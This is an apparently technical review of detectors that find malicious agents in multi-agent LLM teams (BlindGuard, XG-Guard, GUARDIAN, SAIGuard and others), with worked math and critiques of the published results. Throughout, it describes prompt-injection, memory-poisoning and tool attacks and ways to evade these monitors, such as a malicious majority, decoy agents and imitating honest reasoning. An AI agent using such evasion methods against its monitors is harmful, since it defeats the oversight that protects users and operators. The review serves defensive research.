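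The system learns about attacks ten times as fast as it updates its model of normal behaviour. In each round of deployment, it measures change in normal behaviour by comparing the embedding of the round's main message with the average for normal messages over the previous 20 rounds. It measures change in attacks by comparing the round with past attacks and past normal traffic. A larger change in either raises the corresponding learning rate.

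The slow part keeps a running centre of normal behaviour, μ. If z is the embedding of the current round and α the slow learning rate, the update is

new μ = (1 − α)μ + αz.

The further a round lies from this centre, allowing for the usual spread, the more suspicious it looks.

The fast part runs three classifiers on the communication graph. Each receives a reward for accuracy, minus a penalty if its output differs from the majority's. A further penalty discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier attacks, so that learning to recognise a new attack doesn't erase the ability to recognise old ones. A final component marks an attack as "unknown" if it fits none of the known classes.

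OpenEvoShield needs a lot of labels. Its accuracy reward compares each prediction with the truth, so it can keep adapting only if it is given the true answer in every round. Zhang and colleagues also used 2,000 labelled agent histories, half of them attacks, to train a small language model that scores how normal an agent's behaviour is.

The researchers simulated 100 rounds of deployment. The first 30 were stable. In the next 40, a new variant of an attack appeared every five rounds while normal behaviour shifted. In the last 30, four new categories of attack appeared. The table gives, in per cent, the ASR under prompt injection on CSQA and the share of attacks from the new categories that each defence detected.

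| Defence | Rounds 1–30 | Rounds 31–70 | Rounds 71–100 | New attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 65.3 | 73.8 | 0 |
| G-Safeguard | 31.7 | 50.3 | 62.5 | 3.5 |
| INFA-Guard | 23.3 | 45.8 | 62.5 | 3.1 |
| INFA-Guard, training continued | 22.5 | 29.8 | 40.5 | 19.3 |
| OpenEvoShield | 20.1 | 24.5 | 28.5 | 61.8 |

G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard received no training after the first phase, and both ended with an ASR of 62.5%. INFA-Guard's advantage over no defence shrank from 18 points to 11, while G-Safeguard's went from 10 to 11. Continued training alone, which requires new labels, lowered INFA-Guard's final ASR by 22 points. OpenEvoShield's two-speed design brought a further reduction of 12 points. The design therefore reduced ASR less than the new labels did, but it made most of the difference in detecting new categories of attack.

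The first column isn't a like-for-like comparison. Its starting values for G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard are identical to those that INFA-Guard's developers reported for GPT-4o-mini teams, but OpenEvoShield's experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash-Lite. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it, although they give such attackers as their reason for building it.

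OpenEvoShield's handling of normal behaviour is also hard to explain from its published settings. In one example, when a team gained two new tools in the same round that a memory attack began, OpenEvoShield wrongly flagged about 4% of honest agents, compared with 18.3% for the continually trained INFA-Guard. Yet its slow learning rate peaked at 0.00038, so each update moved the centre by at most about 0.04% of the distance to the new behaviour. With one update per round at the base rate of 0.0001, 100 rounds would close about 1% of the gap. Unless each round contains many updates, the centre can hardly have moved. Something in this component does seem to help, because removing it raised false alarms in the last phase from 4.8% to 14.5%.

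Some of the trouble with new tools can be fixed without new labels. Abbasi and colleagues found that when fewer than about half of the tool calls involved tools from the training data, the detectors that had been better on familiar tools became worse than the others. This happened because the detectors had an input for "unknown tool" that was never used in training. Randomly hiding tool names during training largely removed the reversal.

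### The price of new labels

Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBench*, argue that recorded conversations become outdated when the underlying model changes, because different models make different mistakes. In their escape-room tasks, DeepSeek-R1 always chose a correct next puzzle but picked out the genuine clue only 46% of the time. GPT-5.4 picked out the clue 98% of the time and chose a correct puzzle 66% of the time. A detector trained on DeepSeek-R1's errors would therefore have had few examples of the kind GPT-5.4 makes.

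One paper estimates the cost of labelling one recorded run in several existing collections, counting human work at $20 an hour. The labels mark errors rather than attackers, but both kinds of labelling require similar reading. The table compares the paper's own benchmark with three of these collections, TRAIL, Who&When and MAST.

| Collection | Who does the labelling | Estimated cost per run |
|---|---|---|
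| TRAIL | One annotator and four reviewers, 115 minutes in total | $38 |
| Who&When | Three experts who work towards agreement | $9.20 |
| MAST | A language model, with some human checks | Over $1 |
| MAADBench | An answer key generated along with the task | About $0 |

Who&When's labels are the closest match to adversary labels, because its experts name the agent responsible and the step at which things went wrong. At its price per run, labelling 800 runs, the number Wang and colleagues drew for G-Safeguard's prompt-injection data, would cost about $7,400. Most companies could afford that, but collecting real attacks would cost more. If 2% of runs contained an attack, reviewers would have to read 50,000 runs to find 1,000 attacks, and they would have to recognise every attack they came across. This would cost $460,000 by Who&When's method or $1.9 million by TRAIL's. Screening the runs automatically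 first would cut the cost, but it would mostly find the kinds of attack that the screening tool was built to detect.

How often a deployer would need new labels is uncertain. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a new model doesn't always require them. Ma and colleagues found that the performance of supervised detectors varied less across five models than that of language models acting as judges. But the detectors' training data included runs from all five models, so the result gives little evidence of how they would perform on a sixth.

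Labelling agents takes little work when their tasks have an answer key, as exam questions and escape rooms do, but an answer key can't identify an attacker whose answers are correct. A deployer can renew labels from simulated attacks almost as easily by rerunning the attack scripts on each new model, but the new labels cover the same scripts as the old ones.

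## How can a detector be trained on normal conversations only?

A company that already uses agents can record as many ordinary conversations as it likes without simulating attacks. But these conversations contain no examples of malicious agents, so a network trained only on them could get a perfect score by calling every agent normal.

Two related methods get around this by making artificial anomalies from clean runs. BlindGuard (Miao and colleagues, released August 2025) adds random noise to the embeddings of some agents. XG-Guard (Pan and colleagues, released December 2025) pairs agents with the subject of a different conversation. The two papers share three authors, and both were presented at the ACL conference in July 2026.

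### Three views of each agent

BlindGuard turns each agent's answer into an embedding with SentenceBERT, a ready-made model that training leaves unchanged. Write x_i for the embedding of agent i. BlindGuard adds two more lists of numbers, one for the agent's neighbours and one for the whole team of N agents:

neighbours: n_i = Σ_j Â_ij x_j

team: g = (1/N) Σ_k x_k

Here Â_ij is zero unless agents i and j share a link, and it is scaled so that the total doesn't grow with the number of neighbours. A small trained network then takes all three lists and produces a new list, z_i. If an embedding has 384 numbers, a common size, the network receives 1,152 input numbers.

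The team average g gives the network something to compare each agent with, though it can't separate the agents by itself because it is the same for all eight in the fox-hunter team. Agent 2 argues for New Hampshire in a team whose average leans towards England, and the network can learn that such a mismatch is suspicious whatever the question is. Without this context, it would have to assess each answer alone, and New Hampshire is not an abnormal answer in itself. When Miao and colleagues removed the neighbour view, the team view or both in tests with memory attacks, detection got clearly worse, and it dropped most without both.

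### Noise in place of attackers

To make an artificial attacker, BlindGuard picks a random subset of the agents in a clean run and shifts their embeddings:

new x_i = x_i + α‖x_i‖u

Here ‖x_i‖ is the length of the embedding, u is a random vector of length 1, and α sets the size of the noise. At α = 0.8, the noise is 80% as long as the embedding. BlindGuard adds the noise before it computes the neighbour and team views, so the artificial attackers distort those views too, much as real attackers would. Miao and colleagues alter embeddings because rewriting the messages themselves to look malicious would be difficult and resource-intensive.

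Training a detector against invented anomalies is an old idea. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) explains that if the invented points are spread evenly across the space, learning to separate them from normal data amounts to estimating where normal data are dense. This works poorly when each point consists of many numbers, according to *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020). Almost all the random points then land far from any normal data, and the network learns very little from telling them apart. BlindGuard avoids part of this problem by placing every artificial anomaly at a chosen distance from a real answer. But the direction is still random, so the shifted embedding probably doesn't correspond to any sentence an agent would write.

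### What the size of the noise does

The formula makes it possible to work out how different an artificial attacker is from the agent it came from. BlindGuard measures similarity by the angle between two embeddings (cosine similarity), which gives 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given embedding. With 384 numbers, the similarity between the two is typically within about 0.05 of zero. By Pythagoras, the shifted embedding is then √(1 + α²) times as long as the original, and its similarity to the original is about

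1 / √(1 + α²).

Miao and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it helps to explain their test of different values of α. The first column of results below comes from the formula, and the AUCs, in per cent, are their results for random graphs.

| α | Calculated similarity to the original | AUC, prompt injection (CSQA) | AUC, memory attack (PoisonRAG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.9996 | 52.4 | 61.3 |
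| 0.3 | 0.96 | 72.9 | 75.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 73.8 | 80.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 75.1 | 82.7 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 62.7 | 68.9 |

At α = 0.03, the artificial attackers are nearly identical to honest agents, so whatever the network learns from trying to separate them is mostly accidental. Its AUC on prompt injection is close to chance, which is worse than the 77.8% that untrained embeddings reached on the same attack and graph shape.

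At α = 10, the artificial attackers have almost nothing in common with the original answers, so the network can separate them with a very crude test, without learning to detect the smaller shift that a real attacker causes. For instance, it could use length alone, since the shifted embeddings are ten times as long as normal ones. This shortcut also exists at α = 0.8, where they are 28% longer, but it would be useless against real attackers, whose embeddings have ordinary lengths. Rescaling the shifted embeddings to their original length would remove the shortcut, but the formula doesn't do this.

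The choice matters much less between 0.3 and 0.8. Miao and colleagues use 0.8 throughout. They tested no values between 0.8 and 10, so the best value may be higher than 0.8.

The angle is a more likely explanation than the paper's own. The paper describes the artificial attackers as "semantics-aware", with noise that points away from the subject of the conversation, and says that a very small α makes the noise nearly equal in all directions. But in the formula, α affects only the size of the shift. The direction is drawn at random, and a random direction in such a large space hardly ever points away from anything in particular.

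### Pulling normal agents together

BlindGuard now has normal and corrupted agents in the same team, and it trains the network to give them different representations. Let s_ij be the similarity between z_i and z_j, and let P_i be the other agents of the same kind as agent i, either normal or corrupted. The loss is

−(1/N) Σ_i (1/|P_i|) Σ_j log [ e^(s_ij/τ) / (e^(s_ij/τ) + Σ_k e^(s_ik/τ)) ],

where j runs over P_i, k runs over the agents of the other kind, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The fraction in square brackets is near 1, and the loss near 0, when agent i is much more similar to its own kind than to the other.

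Suppose agent i is normal and has a similarity of 0.9 with another normal agent and 0.7 with a corrupted one. With an illustrative τ of 0.5, the fraction is 0.60 and this pair adds 0.51 to the sum. If training lowers the similarity with the corrupted agent to −0.5, the fraction rises to 0.94 and the pair adds only 0.06.

The loss comes from *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), which used it to give items of the same class closely aligned representations. The loss is supervised, but its labels only record which agents received noise. The training program generates them as it adds the noise, so nobody has to find an attacker.

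Miao and colleagues could also have trained an ordinary classifier on these labels, but they decided against it because the classifier might learn to recognise the noise and then fail on real attackers. After training, BlindGuard no longer uses the two categories and only compares the agents in a team with one another.

The artificial attackers also resemble one another even less than they resemble honest agents, whereas three real attackers who all defend New Hampshire from the same script would resemble one another closely. For example, if two honest answers have a similarity of 0.9, then at α = 0.8, adding noise to one of them lowers the similarity to about 0.70, and adding separate noise to both lowers it to about 0.55.

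### From scores to pruned links

In a new conversation, BlindGuard scores each agent by the negative of its average similarity to the team:

score(i) = −(1/N) Σ_j sim(z_i, z_j).

If three agents in a team of four write the same thing and the fourth writes something completely different, every similarity is either 1 or 0. The three similar agents each score −(1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = −0.75, and the fourth scores −(0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = −0.25. The fourth agent has the highest score, so it is the suspect.

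BlindGuard then prunes the links of the three highest-scoring agents. The paper calls this pruning "bidirectional", but its formula removes only outgoing links, as G-Safeguard does. BlindGuard increased the average time for three rounds of conversation only slightly, from 0.53 to 0.56 minutes.

Pruning can stop an attack even when the detector flags the wrong agent. In one case that Miao and colleagues describe, a star-shaped team was answering the fox-hunter question, and BlindGuard flagged the central agent, which was honest. The false answer had already reached the centre from an outer agent. Because the outer agents had no links to one another, cutting the centre's outgoing links stopped the false answer from spreading further. A low attack success rate in a star is therefore not good evidence that the detector found the attackers.

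### When the majority is malicious

If the three similar agents in the team of four are the attackers instead, the similarities don't change, so the scores don't either. The attackers get −0.75, the only honest agent gets −0.25, and BlindGuard cuts off the honest agent.

The same thing happens in larger teams. Let m of the N agents be malicious, let the agents on each side write identically, and let s be the similarity between the two sides. Then

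attacker's score − honest agent's score = (N − 2m)(1 − s) / N.

This is positive only if m is less than half of N. Making the two sides less similar widens the gap but can't change its sign. BlindGuard therefore needs an honest majority, and an honest agent that has been persuaded of the wrong answer counts as malicious for this purpose.

With three attackers, the gap is 25% of (1 − s) in a team of eight, 70% in a team of 20 and 88% in a team of 50. Larger teams should therefore be easier to protect if the number of attackers stays the same. In tests with memory attacks and only three attackers per team, BlindGuard lowered the ASR after three rounds from 29.5% to 5.6% in teams of 20 and from 20.9% to 3.8% in teams of 50.

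An honest majority may still not be enough, because honest agents don't all write alike. Suppose five honest agents reach the same answer by different routes, and any two of them have a similarity of only 0.6. Three attackers follow one script and have a similarity of 0.95 with one another. Each honest agent has a similarity of 0.5 with each attacker. The honest agents then score −0.61 and the attackers −0.68, so every honest agent looks more suspicious than any attacker.

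Miao and colleagues found such errors on a question about the chance that a boy will have to hand in his homework. BlindGuard flagged honest agents that used an unusual format or added their own assumption. It missed malicious agents that stayed on topic and raised plausible objections, such as that substitute teachers often collect homework anyway.

The problem should be worse in teams that divide up the work. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, tested BlindGuard on planted tool outputs, poisoned memories and attacks disguised as ordinary messages. Its AUC was 78% to 82% in teams that spoke in rounds, but only 50% to 55% in asynchronous teams, where each agent starts its task as soon as the work it depends on is ready. The researchers attribute the drop to the lack of rounds, which detectors like BlindGuard rely on. The separate tasks may be just as important, since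 two honest agents have little reason to sound alike if one looks up documents and the other writes the final answer.

A detector can avoid depending on the majority by comparing agents with something outside the team. Xu and colleagues' detector, AcMAS, compares the numbers inside each agent's language model, rather than the text, with a reference that starts as an average over earlier clean runs. Its F1 score, a measure that falls with both missed attackers and false alarms, stayed above 0.90 until half of the agents were malicious, and got worse after that. A fixed reference would not depend on the share of attackers, but in teams that speak in rounds, AcMAS updates its reference after every round with the agents it has just judged normal. Attackers that it misses therefore slowly become part of what counts as normal.

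A fixed reference is harder to use with text. The average answer from last month's conversations contains little about fox hunters, so if today's team is discussing them, every agent would be far from that average. Comparing agents with the rest of their own team solves this problem, but it requires assuming that most of the team is honest.

### How much does the training add?

The score can be calculated directly from SentenceBERT's embeddings, without training, clean runs, noise or a network. Miao and colleagues tried this on CSQA with GPT-4o-mini agents. Each pair of numbers in the table is the AUC followed by the ASR after three rounds, in per cent.

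| Attack and graph | Untrained embeddings | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, chain | 67.56 / 28.33 | 80.00 / 23.67 |
| Prompt injection, tree | 67.56 / 29.67 | 74.67 / 24.00 |
| Prompt injection, star | 66.22 / 21.33 | 85.78 / 22.00 |
| Prompt injection, random | 77.78 / 33.67 | 75.11 / 30.00 |
| Memory attack, chain | 72.89 / 11.33 | 73.78 / 7.00 |
| Memory attack, tree | 71.44 / 11.00 | 72.89 / 7.67 |
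| Memory attack, star | 71.56 / 11.67 | 76.44 / 9.33 |
| Memory attack, random | 74.67 / 9.67 | 75.56 / 8.67 |

Under prompt injection, the untrained version had the higher AUC in random graphs and the lower ASR in star graphs, so the paper's description of it as consistently worse is not quite accurate.

On average, training raised the AUC by 9 points under prompt injection and by 2 points under memory attack. Untrained embeddings account for about 20 of the 29 points that BlindGuard gains over guessing under prompt injection, and for 23 of the 25 under memory attack. In two of the four graph shapes, training added 0.9 points under memory attack. If these tests used 15 teams, as seems likely from the numbers in the cross-attack test, that is a difference of two out of 225 pairs of attacker and honest agent, which is far too small to show that training helped.

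The training does seem useful in chains and stars under prompt injection, where the AUC rose by 12 and 20 points. An agent's position matters a lot in these graphs, and the untrained version ignores the links. The ASR results are more consistent, with lower rates after training in seven of the eight rows. But the exception is the star with the 20-point gain in AUC, so the two measures don't agree very well.

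Most of BlindGuard's ability to find attackers therefore comes from SentenceBERT, which was already trained on ordinary text, and from comparing each agent with the rest of the team. Two older general graph detectors, PREM and TAM, instead look for nodes that don't fit in with their neighbours. On CSQA under prompt injection, PREM's AUC was 52% to 53% and TAM's was 27% to 60%, mostly worse than the untrained embeddings. A poor fit with the neighbours is a weak sign of an attacker in an LLM team, because an attacker's neighbours are the agents it is most likely to have persuaded.

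### Attackers that try to blend in

An attacker who knows how BlindGuard works would try to sound like the majority. Miao and colleagues tested a simple version of this on CSQA. They gave the malicious agents both the correct answer and the false one, and told them to defend the false answer while imitating the reasoning behind the correct one. BlindGuard's AUC was 76% to 84%, depending on the graph, about the same as against the ordinary attack (76% to 83%).

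This may mean that BlindGuard is hard to fool, or that GPT-4o-mini was not very good at the imitation. The researchers didn't measure how much closer the messages had come to those of honest agents, so the result fits both explanations. They acknowledge that carefully written messages could stay close enough to normal to escape detection.

BlindGuard was also tested against a decoy attack, in which one malicious agent writes something unrelated to the question to attract attention while the others stay subtle. After three rounds, the attack success rate was 17.6% in random graphs, 19.3% in chains and 17.3% in stars, compared with 31% to 36% without a defence. The test is easier than it sounds, because BlindGuard flags three agents and the decoy is one of the three attackers, so flagging it still leaves two flags for the other two. The test would be harder if an attacker could make an honest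 agent write nonsense, because flagging that agent would leave only two flags for three attackers.

### XG-Guard and the theme of a conversation

XG-Guard uses an embedding of the whole answer, as BlindGuard does, and a separate embedding for every token (a word or part of a word), so that a few malicious words can still be detected in a long, otherwise harmless answer. It adds the whole-answer embedding to each token embedding to give the token some context. A graph neural network then mixes in information from linked agents. Because this mixing can make an agent hard to distinguish from its neighbours, XG-Guard adds the agent's own embedding back afterwards.

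Next it computes a theme for the conversation. At the level of whole answers, the theme is the average over the team,

p = (1/N) Σ_i h_i,

where h_i is the list of numbers for agent i after these steps. A second theme averages over the tokens. An agent's anomaly score at each level is its distance from the theme. The theme of the fox-hunter conversation will have something to do with hunting and English aristocrats, while a conversation about a mathematics problem will have a completely different one. The detector can therefore handle new subjects without a fixed idea of what a normal answer is about.

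In this respect XG-Guard is closer to BlindGuard than it looks. For embeddings of length 1, an agent's average similarity to everyone in the team is the same as its similarity to the team's average:

(1/N) Σ_j (z_i · z_j) = z_i · ((1/N) Σ_j z_j).

BlindGuard's score is thus also a comparison with a theme, although Miao and colleagues don't use the word. In the team of four, three quarters of the theme comes from the majority and one quarter from the odd agent, so the similarity to it is again 0.75 for each majority agent and 0.25 for the odd one. XG-Guard therefore shares BlindGuard's weakness when attackers are in the majority, because they then set the theme.

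### Combining the two levels

XG-Guard first rescales both sets of scores so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then calculates

final score = answer score + Cov × token score,

where Cov is the covariance between the two sets. The covariance is positive if the two levels tend to rank agents in the same order and negative if they tend to rank them in opposite orders.

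Suppose the attacker in a team of four has an answer score of 1.73 and the three honest agents have −0.58 each. The token scores have the wrong signs, with −1.73 for the attacker and 0.58 for each honest agent. Averaging the two scores would give every agent 0. The covariance between the answer and token scores is −1, so XG-Guard flips the signs of the token scores before adding them to the answer scores. This gives the attacker 3.46 and each honest agent −1.16.

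Something like this case happened in the tests. The table shows Pan and colleagues' AUCs in per cent, averaged over the four graph shapes.

| Attack and benchmark | BlindGuard | XG-Guard, whole answers only | XG-Guard, plain average of both levels | XG-Guard, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 77.9 | 80.4 | 79.8 | 89.7 |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | 83.2 | 78.0 | 68.7 | 93.2 |
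| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 66.6 | 87.6 | 61.1 | 97.8 |
| Tool attack, InjecAgent | 85.8 | 90.7 | 47.9 | 99.2 |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 81.3 | 94.7 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
| Memory attack, CSQA | 74.3 | 87.8 | 82.2 | 93.8 |

For tool attacks, scoring whole answers alone gave an AUC of 90.7%, and averaging in the token scores lowered it to 47.9%. The token scores must have ranked many attackers as more normal than honest agents. Pan and colleagues explain that striking phrases in an attacker's message can pull the token theme towards the attack, leaving honest agents further from it. With the covariance rule, the same token scores raised the AUC to 99.2%.

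The rule always sets the direction of the token scores to match the ranking based on whole answers. This works as long as that ranking is roughly correct. If attackers dominate the theme and the whole-answer ranking wrongly flags the honest agents, the rule will reverse the token scores to match, and the mistake will look more certain than before.

The token scores can also show a human reviewer why XG-Guard flagged an agent. In the published examples, phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details" get high scores, but so do some punctuation marks. SentenceBERT mixes information from the surrounding words into the embedding of a comma, and XG-Guard can't separate it out.

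### Training pairs from swapped themes

XG-Guard also trains on clean runs only. It pairs the agents in each conversation with their own theme, which gives a matching pair, and then with the theme of another conversation chosen at random, which gives a mismatch. The agents who discussed the fox hunter might be matched with the homework question, for example. If s_own is the match with the right theme and s_other the match with the wrong one, both between 0 and 1, the loss for a conversation is

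−[log s_own + a log(1 − s_other)].

The constant a sets how much the mismatched pairs count. Pan and colleagues see these pairs as a stand-in for malicious agents, which may depart from the intended conversation to change the result or steal data.

With their settings, the network probably learns little about attackers from the mismatched pairs. Depending on the benchmark, a is set between 0.00001 and 0.0001. With s_own at 0.9, s_other at 0.6 and a at 0.0001, the matching pair contributes 0.105 to the loss and the mismatched pair 0.00009. The mismatched pair influences training about as much as the matching pair only when s_other is within about 0.0001 of 1, a perfect match. The main effect of the mismatched pairs is probably to rule out a useless solution in which every agent matches every theme perfectly.

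Much of XG-Guard's accuracy may therefore come from the ready-made embeddings and the comparison with the team, as BlindGuard's does. Testing an untrained version would settle this, but the published ablations remove only the token level and the covariance rule. Even without the token level, XG-Guard had a higher AUC than BlindGuard on five of the six benchmarks, by 21 points on GSM8K and by 13 on each of the two memory attacks. Both methods then start from the same kind of embedding, so the difference must come from the network, the distance measure or the training. The links between agents seem to contribute little to the difference, because the AUC for tool attacks was 90.67% in all four graph shapes.

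### What each method takes an attack to be

BlindGuard simulates an attack by moving the representation of an agent's normal answer a fixed distance in a random direction, while leaving other agents in the team unchanged. XG-Guard simulates one by comparing a team's unaltered answers with a different conversation. Because this mismatch affects all the agents at once, XG-Guard's network is never trained on a team in which one member disagrees with the rest.

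XG-Guard's mismatches have the advantage of being real text. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* notes that examples taken from real images or real English are more informative to a detector than random pixels or random words. The most informative examples are true anomalies that an expert has confirmed, and even a few of them can improve detection considerably. Adversary labels provide examples of this kind, but both methods try to do without them.

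A swapped theme looks most like a tool attack, in which an agent asks for someone's personal details in the middle of another task. It looks least like prompt injection on a multiple-choice question, because an agent that argues for the answer "New Hampshire" is still discussing where the fox hunter lives. XG-Guard's results are consistent with this, with an average AUC of 99.2% for tool attacks and 89.7% for prompt injection on CSQA, the lowest of the six.

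Random noise has no topic, so BlindGuard's training doesn't favour off-topic attacks in the same way. But a false answer that stays on topic and copies the honest agents' style may be much closer to a normal answer than the noise is at α = 0.8. Neither method trains on answers like this, although a capable attacker would try to write them.

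## Can reconstruction errors or internal states reveal a malicious agent?

BlindGuard and XG-Guard compare an agent with the rest of its team, so they fail once attackers dominate the team. Another approach uses clean runs to train a model that compresses a conversation into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. The model can keep only the patterns that clean runs share, so it rebuilds unfamiliar conversations badly. The size of the mistake, called the reconstruction error, is the anomaly score. Other detectors examine the numbers a language model calculates internally while it reads or writes a message.

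### Reconstruction with two numbers

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for how firmly an agent states its answer and one for how much evidence it gives. In clean runs the two usually rise and fall together, so a model limited to one number per message can store their average and use it for both when it rebuilds the message.

In the fox-hunter team, agent 4 argues for England with values of 0.8 and 0.7. The model stores 0.75 and rebuilds both values as 0.75, so the squared error is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. Agent 1 insists on New Hampshire with hardly any evidence, with values of 0.9 and 0.1. The model stores 0.5, so the error is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, which is 64 times as large.

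Agent 1 would get the same error even if most of the team wrote as it does, because the standard comes from clean runs, not from the majority. But an attacker that invents plenty of evidence could score 0.9 and 0.9, which the model rebuilds perfectly, and an honest agent that gives a short, confident answer would look like an attacker. The compression must also be too tight to store both numbers, because otherwise the model would rebuild every message perfectly, including attacks.

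### GUARDIAN trains on the conversation it protects

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, NeurIPS 2025) uses neither labels nor separate clean runs. Its detector represents a team's conversation as a graph with one node for each agent in each round, so four agents talking for three rounds produce 12 nodes. Links run from an agent's message in one round to the agents that read it in the next. BERT, a pretrained language model, turns each message into an embedding.

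An encoder compresses this graph in two steps. A graph neural network processes each round, and a Transformer (the type of network behind LLMs) then combines the rounds. Two decoders work from the result. One rebuilds the message embeddings of the current round, and the other predicts which links exist. Training lowers

α × (error in the messages) + (1 − α) × (error in the links),

plus a term that penalises the encoder for keeping more information than it needs. The developers expect the link error to expose messages that someone altered in transit. It's not obvious why it should, since altering a message leaves the link where it was.

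After each round, GUARDIAN removes the agent with the highest score and trains further on what remains. In one published case, four agents disagreed about a mathematics problem. GUARDIAN removed the attacker after the first round and an agent that had made an honest mistake after the second. The last two agents agreed on the right answer.

GUARDIAN is weakest in the first round, because its training data then include the attacker. The attacker stands out only if the honest agents are numerous and similar enough to dominate the training, so GUARDIAN probably needs an honest majority too. The developers mostly tested teams of four, with no attacker, one malicious agent, or messages altered in transit. The table shows percentage accuracy for GPT-4o teams with one malicious agent. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and FEVER contains claims to check against evidence.

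| Benchmark | Ordinary debate | DyLAN | GUARDIAN, current round only | GUARDIAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.2 | 80.1 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| MATH | 45.2 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 72.1 |
| FEVER | 22.2 | 37.3 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

DyLAN selects useful agents as the team works and stops early when they agree. Although it isn't a security defence, it achieves most of GUARDIAN's improvement over ordinary debate. GUARDIAN scores about two points higher than DyLAN on samples of 100 questions, each run three times. GUARDIAN's main novelty, using the history of earlier rounds, adds about one point.

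Including the history could lower accuracy in larger teams. On MATH with GPT-3.5 Turbo and no attacker, the full version's accuracy fell from 55.1% with three agents to 45.5% with seven, while the version without history rose from 50.2% to 53.2%. The paper describes GUARDIAN's performance across team sizes as consistent.

Zhou, Wang and Yang also report how often GUARDIAN's removals were correct, giving earlier rounds more weight. With one malicious agent, the rate was 72% to 93%, and highest on FEVER. But undefended GPT-3.5 Turbo teams answered only 18% of the FEVER questions correctly under this attack. If removing an honest agent with a wrong answer counts as correct, as it does in the published case, removing an agent at random would often be correct too. The experiments include neither a random baseline nor G-Safeguard.

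### SAIGuard checks a message before delivery

SAIGuard uses clean runs and estimates how a message would affect the team before any agent reads it. An embedding model turns each agent's role, memory, tools and history into a list of numbers. SAIGuard appends the incoming message's embedding to the recipient's list and zeros to every other agent's list. A two-layer graph neural network then passes this information along the links between agents to simulate two rounds of conversation without calling the agents' own models.

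The result is a simulated state x_i for each agent, and pooling these gives a state g for the whole team. A decoder produces rebuilt versions, x̂_i and ĝ, and training on clean runs lowers

α‖ĝ − g‖² + (1 − α)(1/N) Σ_i ‖x̂_i − x_i‖².

The first term is the team-level error and the second is the average agent-level error. In use, SAIGuard raises an alarm if the team's error or any single agent's error exceeds a threshold based on clean runs.

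Shi and colleagues justify the team-level error with a pilot test on six agents. A tool attack changed each agent's state by at most 3% but changed the team's state by 52%, and they conclude that small changes build up as agents communicate. The paper doesn't specify the pooling function used to compute the 52% figure, but if the team's state is an average of the agents' states, this conclusion is hard to accept. An average can't move further than the member that moved most, so a 52% change would require the average vector's length to be at most about 6% of that of the longest agent state vector. The agents' states would have to cancel one another out almost completely, which is unlikely for agents working on the same task.

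The ablations also suggest a modest role for the simulation. They use the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are real) with recall R (the share of attacks that the detector catches):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged agents that are attackers, and recall, the share of attackers that are flagged. If a detector flags two of three attackers and one innocent agent, its precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. On memory attacks, SAIGuard's F1 was 98.7%. It fell to 97.8% without the team-level error in training and to 96.0% without the simulated communication.

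When SAIGuard finds a harmful message from outside, it blocks the message or replaces the malicious prompt with a harmless one. If someone has altered a message between two agents, it discards the message and asks the sender to write it again. It does not remove any agent's links. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, averaged over chains, trees, stars and random graphs of eight agents.

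| Attack and benchmark | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 19.3 | 9.4 | 12.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| Tool attack, InjecAgent | 54.1 | 18.1 | 28.1 | 17.5 | 9.6 |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 51.2 | 39.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 3.4 |
| Messages altered in transit, MMLU | 14.0 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Average | 34.6 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 16.5 | 5.4 |

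Memory attacks account for four fifths of SAIGuard's 11-point lead over XG-Guard, but the rivals may have had little chance of doing better on these attacks. All three rivals score 39% to 40%, barely above the 37.5% of agents who are attackers (three in a team of eight). The count apparently includes the attackers, since most of the detailed results for memory attacks are multiples of 1/320, which fits 40 questions with eight agents each. Pruning leaves an attacker's own answer false, whereas SAIGuard replaces the poisoned input, so the attacker can start answering correctly.

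SAIGuard leads XG-Guard by eight points on tool attacks, where the count covers only the other agents, but by less than one point on prompt injection. On prompt injection, G-Safeguard did better than SAIGuard in star graphs (7.1% against 10.2%) and slightly better in random graphs.

Part of SAIGuard's remaining advantage may come from checking the incoming text, which contains a planted instruction in full, while the other detectors work from what the agent writes afterwards. Reconstruction alone achieves much less. In the same tests, attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time on average against DOMINANT, an older graph detector that also rebuilds points and links, which was barely better than no defence. DOMINANT did better in the escape-room tasks of Ma and colleagues, where the errors were ordinary mistakes. It had the highest AUC there of any method trained only on normal data, at just 70%.

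### A-Trust measures attention

Each attention head in an LLM gives every earlier token a weight, which sets how much that token contributes to the next step of the calculation. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) found that these weights follow different patterns for faulty and sound messages. Their detector, A-Trust, runs each message that one agent sends another through Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers of 32 heads. It averages the weights that each head gives to the message's tokens, then averages over the layers, which reduces each message to 32 numbers.

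The second average is a strange choice because head 5 in one layer has no special connection with head 5 in the next, so each of the 32 numbers mixes unrelated signals. The paper's claim that particular heads specialise in particular faults is therefore doubtful, even if the numbers work well as inputs for a classifier.

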